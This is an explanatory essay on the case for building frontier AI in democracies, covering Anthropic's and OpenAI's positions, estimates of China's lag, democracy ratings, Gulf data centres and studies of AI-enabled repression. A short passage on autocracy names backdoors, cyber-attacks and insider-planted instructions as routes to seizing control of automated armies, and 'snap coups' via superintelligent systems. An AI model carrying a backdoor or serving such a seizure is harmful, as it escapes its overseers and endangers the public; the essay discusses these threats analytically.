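# Should frontier AI be developed in democracies? The arguments for and against

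## What is claimed, and the facts it starts from

Several AI companies, officials and scholars, most of them American, argue that democracies rather than autocracies should build the most capable AI systems. The autocracy they have in mind is nearly always China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build such systems, have both argued this publicly since 2024, and the idea of a race with China has shaped American policy under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Critics answer that democracies cannot secure an advantage, that trying to secure one makes a dangerous race worse, or that building AI in a democracy does not put it under democratic control.

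Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is the plainest recent statement of the view. The company wrote that a good outcome "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". It argues that a country's political system shapes the rules its developers work under, and that those rules help determine how safe the technology is and whose interests it serves. Anthropic has a stake in this, since Chinese laboratories are its competitors and it would benefit from measures that hold them back.

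People who agree with that sentence can still want quite different things. At least four claims go under the same heading:

- Only democracies should build frontier AI. Few people put it so baldly, but Amodei's "entente strategy" of 2024 points this way. In the passage that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democracies cuts its adversaries off from chips until they prefer to "give up competing with democracies" and take a share of the benefits instead.
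- Democracies should build it first. Others may follow, so long as a democracy holds each new capability before they do. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help: had a Chinese laboratory got there first, Beijing would have had the first use of it.
- Democracies should keep a lead of a stated size. Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months by 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested about two years in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*.
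- The data centres should stand on democratic soil. Aschenbrenner wanted the big computing clusters in the United States and not "in dictatorships that offer easy money". An American company could be first by two years and still break this rule, by training its model in a friendly autocracy.

### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. By one common definition, AGI could do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, while superintelligence would far outperform people.

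Compute is the chips and computing time that developers need to train a model and run it for users. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI, ahead of talent and data, and attributes most past gains in capability to using more of it.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy, including a thief, can run the model and alter it. Most leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download.

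Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries. The United States imposed broad controls on China in October 2022 and has tightened them several times since.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's consent. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, which gives the weaker model part of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

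### How the claim took shape

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to China to 2017. That year, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulatory limits on work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and controls followed in 2022.

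Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's approach. This connection gives Transformer no obvious motive to disparage that approach.

Three essays in 2024 turned the worry about China into an argument about political systems. Aschenbrenner's came first, in June. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he expected that a dictator who had it could never be removed, because robotic police would not mutiny. He thought a close race would leave both sides no room for caution, while a two-year lead would let the democracies use some of that time for safety work. The lead would also put the United States in a position to offer China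 non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. He said he preferred democracies because he does not know which values are correct, and democracies are better at noticing and undoing mistakes. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, which Transformer reports now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

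Altman's article appeared in the Washington Post in July. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described two possible worlds, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. He wrote that "there is no third option". He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, a trade policy covering export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He complained in an interview that week that government was not taking the matter seriously enough (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

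In October Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which contains the entente strategy. His proposed coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer AI's economic benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He said the advantage might be temporary. The following January, Amodei (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most scientific fields by 2027, and that the incoming Trump administration could secure a historic advantage for "the free world" if it kept export controls strong.

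Anthropic has kept making the argument about chips ever since. Tarun Chhabra told the Senate on the company's behalf in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). He had been a technology adviser in the Biden White House, and Transformer lists him among the people behind the 2022 controls, so he was defending a policy he had helped to make. The *2028* paper of May 2026 then described two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in the controls and curbs distillation, and American models are one to two years ahead with a growing lead. In the other, it does neither, and China has caught up or nearly caught up. Amodei has since given another reason for keeping the lead, in an essay on pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.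 He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

### Spreading AI, or keeping it scarce

Altman and Amodei agree about the threat but disagree about what to do. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman would win by getting American AI into as many friendly hands as possible, and Amodei by withholding the chips that make rival AI possible. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first in years, which developers in allied countries can download and run themselves. Anthropic wants the best hardware kept scarce and the frontier controlled by a few accountable laboratories, and it regards wide distribution as a risk to be managed. After the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the markets in January 2025 with a cheaply trained model, Amodei concluded that the chip controls were working and should be tightened,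 while many others concluded that they had failed.

Each plan would benefit the company behind it. The allied countries that Altman wants to supply are OpenAI's customers. Anthropic does well when buyers value caution and competitors find its models hard to copy.

The two positions overlap. Altman's four steps include export controls and security measures to protect the lead, and Anthropic's three recommendations include promoting American AI abroad. They disagree mainly about what counts as success. A short lead may be enough to get most of the world running on American models, provided the models are cheap and easy to get. But if the aim is for China to lack some capability for a year or more, market share does little to help, and an open-weight release near the frontier defeats it. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, took the case for spreading American technology further than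 Altman does, arguing that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to learn to make their own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees.

### The argument in five premises

These authors all rely on roughly the same argument. It has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. Frontier AI confers great military and economic power on whoever has it. This fails if AI turns out to resemble electricity, a technology that rivals can all possess without any of them dominating the rest.
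2. Autocracies would use that power to repress their own people and coerce others. This fails if frontier models add little to what such governments already do with cameras, informers and older software, or if democracies would use them in much the same way.
3. The place of development decides who controls the AI and under what rules. This fails if models and their weights cross borders easily, or if companies in democracies escape public control in practice.
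4. Democracies can keep a lead. This fails if smuggling, distillation, theft and China's own inventions close the gap as fast as American spending opens it.
5. Keeping the lead costs less than it gains. This fails if the effort to stay ahead pushes both sides into building systems that neither can control.

Not every supporter needs all five premises. Someone who asks only that data centres be located in democracies can stay neutral on whether a lead will last. But those who want only democracies to build frontier AI need a much stronger version of the fourth premise, because even a long lead would not stop China from building it. The coalition would have to force China to stop or persuade it to.

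Being first matters only if something is settled when the first side arrives. Aschenbrenner argued that if AI takes over the work of improving AI, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and the side ahead at that point might never lose its advantage. Anthropic speaks of where people build the best systems "first", but it describes a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. In such a contest, I would expect staying ahead to matter much more than arriving first.

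Authors also differ on how much power the first premise involves. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Amodei's "robust military superiority" with Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage. Amodei treats military superiority as one source of leverage among several, including economic benefits. Aschenbrenner's term comes close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. Someone could accept Amodei's version and reject Aschenbrenner's.

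Someone can also accept the strong version and still reject the conclusion. Tegmark, who has led a research group on AI safety since 2017, thinks AGI would be enormously powerful and opposes the entente strategy for that reason. He calls the race to build it a "suicide race" because he expects developers to reach AGI before anyone knows how to control it. The winner would then be no better off than the loser, unlike in an ordinary arms race. He disputes the fifth premise, and his objection would stand even if the other four were true.

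### Who builds frontier models, and how far China trails

As of December 2026, American companies build the frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capability, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into an index, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. The United States is therefore the only democracy currently building frontier models. Calling them all American takes some judgement, though, because Epoch AI's record-setters include Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London. More democracies help make the chips, for which Anthropic credits firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as American ones.

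On the same index, Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A seven-month lag means, roughly, that the best Chinese model scores what the best American model scored seven months earlier. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with China in April 2026, Mahmood told members that the gap was generally put at about seven months, while Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, said "several months or more". A month later, Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and warned that such estimates are uncertain.

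Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, which probably makes it look smaller than it is. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would bring it to about nine months. The adjustment is one analyst's judgement, and nobody has measured it.

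The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates the gap from chips instead. It estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Given how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes. There is little evidence for the distillation estimate, so the agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not strong confirmation.

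Other widely quoted numbers are differences in test scores, which can make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% is the difference between DeepSeek's score of 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a difference of 28%. The models and dates differ somewhat, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests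 on which Chinese models do worse. Still, the gap varies so much with the choice of test that it is a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish them too, and some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's newest large one. Tom's Hardware confuses the two gaps when it warns that China may fall "up to nine months" behind, because it starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, which was for open-weight models.

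Anthropic asks for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is roughly two to three times the average since 2023. The biggest gap Epoch has recorded is near the bottom of that range. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which is close to where they are now. So the premise that democracies can keep a lead could mean keeping the present lead of about seven months or roughly doubling it, which would be much harder. There is also no agreement on how big a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before they would accept a slowdown, and none of them had a clear answer.

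There is also some doubt about whether China is racing to build AGI. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI chiefly as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Transformer points out that China's main national AI plan never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state drive for AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their budgets are far smaller than those of their American rivals. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese state to pursue AGI once it saw what was at stake, and its present plans don't rule that out. Anthropic also worries that, even if China stayed a few months behind, putting AI to use faster in its economy and security services could outweigh the American advantage in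 models.

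## What counts as a democracy, and as developing AI in one

Anthropic writes that responsibility for how advanced AI develops should rest with "democratically elected governments". Taken literally, this phrase requires only that a government be fairly elected. Political scientists call a country that meets this test an electoral democracy. Its elections are free, fair and regular, every adult can vote, parties compete freely, the winners actually govern, and speech and the press are free enough for the contest to be fair. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that can restrain the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally.

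A government that wins a fair election and then ignores the courts is democratic only in the electoral sense. Anthropic fears censorship, surveillance and the repression of dissidents by autocracies. Between elections, judges, legislators and journalists do the most to stop an elected government from doing the same things. Anthropic's reasons therefore support requiring liberal democracy, although its wording requires only electoral democracy.

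### How the countries score

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg combines answers from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts into a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord and colleagues, 2026), also sorts countries into the two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that aren't free or fair enough to count as democratic, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100.

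| Country | V-Dem index, 2025 | V-Dem type | Freedom House score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | Liberal democracy | 89, Free |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | Liberal democracy | 93, Free |
| Britain | 0.69 | Electoral democracy | 92, Free |
| United States | 0.57 | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |
| India | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
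| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| China | 0.04 | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |

The scores are more informative than the types. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between types arbitrary. Malaysia and Singapore both score 0.36 on the liberal index, yet Malaysia counts as an electoral democracy and Singapore as an electoral autocracy. Nord and colleagues mark Britain and the United States as possible liberal democracies because both are close to the cut-off.

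EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group, produces the third widely used rating. It scores countries out of ten on elections, the working of government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. Countries that score 8 or more are full democracies. The 2024 edition rated Taiwan and Britain as full democracies, France, India and the United States as flawed ones, and China and the United Arab Emirates as authoritarian. In EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the United States scores 7.65 and is still a flawed democracy, while India's score fell by 0.33 points, one of the larger falls of any country.

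Some experts rate India a flawed democracy, while V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy, so whether it belongs in a coalition of democracies depends on which index the coalition uses. This matters in practice because India is a potentially attractive site for data centres. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modelled the returns on a data centre in ten countries and found the Emirates the most attractive site, followed by the United States. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth place to second, and the top two sites would then both be autocracies by V-Dem's classification.

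### Whether the preference still favours the United States

All three ratings of the United States fell between 2024 and 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*. V-Dem's rating fell from 0.75 to 0.57, Freedom House's from 84 to 81 and EIU's from 7.85 to 7.65. The 2025 V-Dem score is the country's lowest since 1965 and is below that of every other member of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. Before 2017, the United States scored higher than most of them.

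The fall in V-Dem's index is by far the steepest. Nord and colleagues report that only six countries have had a bigger one-year drop since 2000, five of them after military coups. The decline is mostly in the liberal part of the index. The measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in a year, while the measures of election quality did not change.

EIU says that American courts "held the line" in 2025 and limited the damage, whereas V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints is at its lowest in more than a century. All such ratings depend on the judgement of the people who fill in the forms, and some academics reject them. But even V-Dem's principal investigators, who complain that the annual report overstates the decline of democracy around the world and uses inflated language, call the American fall the largest annual decline in the country's history.

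When the 2024 essays arguing for democratic AI appeared, V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy. Someone who applied their principle strictly today might prefer frontier AI to be built in France, Canada or Taiwan. None of those countries has the hardware, so in practice the choice is still between the United States and China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute at about 75% in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5%.

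Supporters can reply that the difference between those two remains enormous, and on these numbers they are right. The United States scores 0.57 on V-Dem's index, much closer to top-ranked Denmark (0.88) than to China (0.04). Americans can also still vote their government out, which people in China cannot do.

The reply settles who is preferable, but Amodei's original argument was that his coalition should have military superiority. That is safe only if the coalition's leading member can be trusted with such power, and being better than China does not show that it can. V-Dem's score for the United States also fell by 0.18 in one year, and the shortest lead Anthropic is asking for is at least that long. The government could therefore become rather different before a lead ran out. Supporters could respond by spreading frontier AI development across several democracies, so that no single country's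 decline would decide the outcome, but that would require building capacity that Europe now lacks.

### Five meanings of "developed in"

Even people who agree on which countries are democracies can mean different things by developing AI in one. They may have in mind:

- Where the chips run. Whoever holds the ground can cut the power, seize the machines and perhaps copy the weights stored on them.
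- Where the firm has its registered office. This decides much of the company law, tax and regulation that it lives under.
- Who owns it. Owners take the profits and, if they hold enough shares, choose the directors.
- Who works there. Staff carry the know-how in their heads and can refuse to do things, or leave. Many of those at American laboratories come from abroad.
- Whose law can compel it. A state may order a firm to hand over data, stop a release or serve the army, and such orders can reach past the border. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, American authorities can demand data that an American provider keeps on servers overseas.

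These mostly coincide for an American company that trains its models in Texas, which may be why people seldom separate them, but they differ in other cases.

| Case | Chips | Registered office | Owner | Staff | Law that can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model trained in Texas | United States | United States | Mainly American, with foreign stakes | Mainly in the United States | American |
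| OpenAI model run at Stargate UAE | Emirates | United States | Site Emirati, model American | Developers mainly in the United States | American and Emirati |
| Google DeepMind | Google's data centres, in several countries | Britain | American | Large offices in Britain and the United States | British and American |
| Chinese laboratory renting chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | China | Chinese | Mainly in China | Chinese, with Malaysian law over the site |
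| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group | Varies | Singapore | Chinese | Varies | Singaporean, and Chinese through the parent |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge where AI is developed by the location of the chips. They argue that the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. The Malaysian case is hard to reconcile with this. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia remains under Chinese law, keeps its engineers in China and takes its weights back there when it finishes. Malaysia can decide only whether the data centre keeps running. Hosting gives a country power over AI mainly when it also has some leverage over the developer or is prepared to use force.

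### Data centres and money in the Gulf

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, builds the site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate it. The planned capacity was one gigawatt, about five times what OpenAI's flagship site at Abilene, Texas, was running in December 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The site is part of a five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati governments had announced a week earlier. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones at home. OpenAI included the project in a programme to help countries build on what it calls "democratic AI rails", though the host is a closed autocracy with a score of 0.08.

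Saudi Arabia has taken the same approach with Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

American companies go to the Gulf because it has money and electricity and because building there is quick. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the Emirates, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They calculate that a year's delay costs a mid-sized American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Their figures leave out the war with Iran, whose armed forces have publicly threatened Stargate UAE. One estimate puts the rise in the price of war insurance in the Gulf at nineteenfold. If the war dragged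 on, the Emirates would drop from first place to sixth in the model.

Defenders of these projects argue that Americans run the machines and that Washington can withhold future chips if the host misbehaves. Officials add that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China. These controls give the United States strong leverage in ordinary times but are weaker against theft. Chips must hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so OpenAI has to send the weights to Abu Dhabi even if it trains its models in Texas and uses the Gulf site only to serve customers. If someone copied the weights, withholding future chips would not undo the theft. Aschenbrenner's warning about clusters in dictatorships was largely about this danger.

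Amodei has tried to distinguish hosting from investment. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would give authoritarian governments part of the supply chain of a very powerful technology. He thought a purely financial stake was different, even though it would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the company's next funding round that September.

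The line is reasonable as far as it goes, since a shareholder with a few per cent cannot inspect the weights or order a release. But Amodei himself pointed out that a company hoping for more money in the next round will find it harder to refuse a favour in the meantime. He proposed to take whatever money came without conditions and to refuse if the investors asked for more. Outsiders have no good way to check whether a company is doing that.

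### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic also applies an ownership test to its customers. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or through intermediaries, by firms headquartered in places where it does not offer its products. China is the main target. Before the rule, a Chinese group could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that the parent's government could require the subsidiary to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could help to distill its models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule also keeps Claude away from Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in it as well.

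This rule uses ownership as a proxy for legal control, which is Anthropic's concern but is hard to observe. A shareholding of more than 50% is easy to look up, but this simple test makes some mistakes. It allows a firm that is 45% Chinese-owned, even if its founders and engineers live in Shanghai, and excludes a majority-owned subsidiary that Beijing has never contacted. The threshold is also less strict than Amodei's memo, in which he worried about the influence of investors who would own far less than half of Anthropic.

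The rule also doesn't separate democracies from autocracies. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia score almost as low as China on V-Dem's index, but they are on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so a company owned by the Emirati state can be a customer. Anthropic says it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule. That is a defensible reason to treat China differently, but it means that in practice the company applies "authoritarian" only to a short list of America's rivals.

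### When a democratic government can take the model

The Texan case looks easy because the answer in every column of the table is the United States, but American law can also compel companies to work for the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make firms accept and prioritise government orders for national defence. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could use the Act to demand a model's weights, or a version without its maker's restrictions. People often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, as the reason no Chinese company can be independent of Beijing.

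Both states can force a company to work for them, but an American company can resist more easily than a Chinese one, which can do very little. An American company can sue the government in open court and sometimes win, newspapers can report the dispute, and Congress can change the law. These protections belong to the liberal half of democracy, where V-Dem recorded most of the American decline. If they weakened much further, an AI company could have its chips, offices, owners and staff in a country with fair elections and still be unable to refuse any demand from its government.

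### What each argument requires

The argument about repression depends on who has legal control over the company developing the AI, more than on where the data centre is. To stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, someone must be able to refuse the government, and that depends on which country's law binds the company and whether the courts will back a refusal. The customers also matter, since an American company that sold a surveillance system to an autocrat would help him repress people even if it had built the whole system in the United States.

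The security argument concerns control of weights and chips, because a thief with a copy of the weights can ignore the developer's registration, shareholders and legal obligations. This supports Aschenbrenner's demand that the clusters be built in the United States, and it is the strongest objection to Stargate UAE. But a friendly autocracy with good security would do as well as a democracy, unless one adds that democracies make more reliable allies or seldom fight each other.

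Anthropic's argument about developers' rules depends on which government can regulate the developer while it trains and tests its models. Pacing depends on this too, because a democracy can slow its AI companies down only if its laws bind them and they cannot avoid those laws by moving the work to Abu Dhabi.

Altman's plan to spread American AI has the loosest requirements. It can succeed with the chips almost anywhere if American companies are in charge, so he can consistently call a data centre in an autocracy "democratic AI". Under Aschenbrenner's standard, building that data centre would be a mistake.

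## Whether frontier AI makes autocracy stronger and longer-lasting

The second premise in the case for democratic AI is that autocracies would use AI to repress their own people and coerce others. Many supporters add that an autocracy with powerful enough AI might never fall. Their argument is about the people who carry out a ruler's orders.

### The people a ruler depends on

A dictator needs other people to police the country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's hold over their institutions, describes two ways police and soldiers restrain the government they serve. If the government mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders. In Romania in December 1989, the army fired on protesters, then changed sides within about a week, and Nicolae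 Ceaușescu's government fell.

AI could remove this restraint in stages:

1. Software watches. It goes through messages, calls and camera footage that no secret police has ever had the staff to go through.
2. Software sorts. It picks out the people likely to protest or organise, including some who have never said anything disloyal.
3. Machines enforce. Armed drones or robots carry out orders that a conscript might have refused.
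4. The ruler then needs the cooperation of only a handful of people, and neither a mutiny nor a mass protest can bring him down.

Anthropic makes this argument in its *2028* paper, which says that dependence on human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy run by AI would have no such limits. The four tools that worry him are autonomous weapons, surveillance, strategic advice to the ruler, and propaganda from AI agents that get to know each citizen over years. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls the resulting repression "potentially permanent". Aschenbrenner similarly describes robotic police who would never mutiny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that non-democratic regimes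 could become more stable, partly because of loyal automated armies and bureaucracies.

Governments already use software to watch and sort people, but none has reached the third stage, an army that works without soldiers. The claim that AI could make autocracy permanent depends mainly on that stage, because a soldier under constant surveillance can still refuse to shoot. Surveillance does make a mutiny harder to organise, since the plotters have to talk to each other, so the first two stages give a regime some protection even without the third.

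Even complete automation might protect the regime better than it protects the ruler. Many dictators lose power to insiders, and an automated army obeys whoever controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions backdoors, cyber-attacks and instructions that insiders slip into the software as ways to take control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such arguments, warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system. A ruler who replaces a hundred thousand soldiers with a few dozen engineers depends on the loyalty of those engineers. But an engineer who seized the system would inherit the same obedient army, so the dictatorship could survive several changes of ruler.

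### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI already helps an autocracy keep control is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study by four university economists of Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition. They matched local episodes of unrest, from a database of news events, with government purchasing contracts and the software the suppliers later registered. According to ScienceBlog, the sample included 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts between 2013 and 2019.

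Police in places with unrest bought more facial recognition, mostly in the next quarter. They might have bought more for some other reason, so the economists also looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather. Weather affects whether people gather in the street but otherwise has little to do with police budgets. The results were similar.

Police buy the most facial recognition cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless even if they worked. The economists therefore compared how different places responded to weather that tends to bring people out. The same weather led to less unrest where the police had built up more facial recognition by the previous quarter. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the policing was responsible, rather than something else about places that buy a lot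 of technology.

After buying more facial recognition, the police forces also hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the argument about human enforcers, but it supports only a modest version of it, because the police still needed officers, and officers at desks can also refuse orders.

The suppliers benefited from the unrest. The economists looked at each firm's first contract with police in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after such a contract, firms were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. The economists call this loop "AI-tocracy", because spending on repression funds AI that makes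 further repression easier.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the loop self-sustaining and resistant to the usual ways of limiting autocrats. Beraja and colleagues are more cautious, describing the new products as mostly small inventions. They do not think that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

It isn't clear that language models would create the same loop. Facial recognition improves with the kind of data that police collect. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a trade-off for China, whose researchers gain data from surveillance but lose creativity to censorship. Compute is the scarce input for frontier models, and police footage can't replace it. Repression may therefore help China's frontier laboratories less than it helped its camera companies, though that wouldn't make the models any less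 useful to the police.

### Surveillance exports

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021, in which firms in 36 countries sold surveillance AI to customers in 136. China was the biggest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology would suggest, and were especially likely to buy it from China. In years of unrest, they bought more surveillance AI from China, but not more robots or other advanced goods. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and American exports of surveillance AI did not go disproportionately to either kind of regime. Because American firms may be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, the economists repeated their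 comparisons without the United States and got very similar results.

Anthropic says that Chinese exports have enabled foreign autocrats to stifle dissent and have entrenched authoritarian rule. The export study supports a weaker claim, that the purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. A government that is dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort, and it might have dismantled the courts without them.

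The raw counts also suggest that holding China back would not cut off the supply. Chinese firms made only about 15% of the deals. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 purchases, of which 2.2 were from China and 0.8 from the United States, so most came from elsewhere. In "smart city" systems, which typically include public surveillance, Germany had 124 deals to China's 158. Surveillance systems can also have ordinary uses, and it matters a good deal who buys them, since mature democracies made about twice as many purchases each as the other countries.

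### Xinjiang, and what newer models add

Anthropic's main example of AI repression is Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale in 2017. Security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and the company argues that people alone could not have managed repression on that scale. But the system also used an enormous number of people, including police recruits, checkpoint guards, camp staff and officials sent to stay in Uyghur homes. AI helped them choose targets but did not replace them.

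All of this ran on technology well behind today's frontier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. It finds that they share features such as merged databases, weak oversight and overreliance on automation, and that these features are "not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI systems". The features also do not correspond neatly to the type of government, so a democracy could run a repressive system on old models even if it also builds the most advanced ones.

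Language models add to state surveillance and censorship chiefly by interpreting what people write. Cameras can identify faces but not opinions, and keyword filters miss the puns people use in place of banned phrases. A language model can often interpret those puns. In 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database for "public opinion work" that pointed to a system using language models to find and label politically sensitive posts. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites the report as grounds for concern about Chinese models, though the censorship built into those models is a separate matter. However, labelling posts is easy for a language model, so censors don't need the best one.

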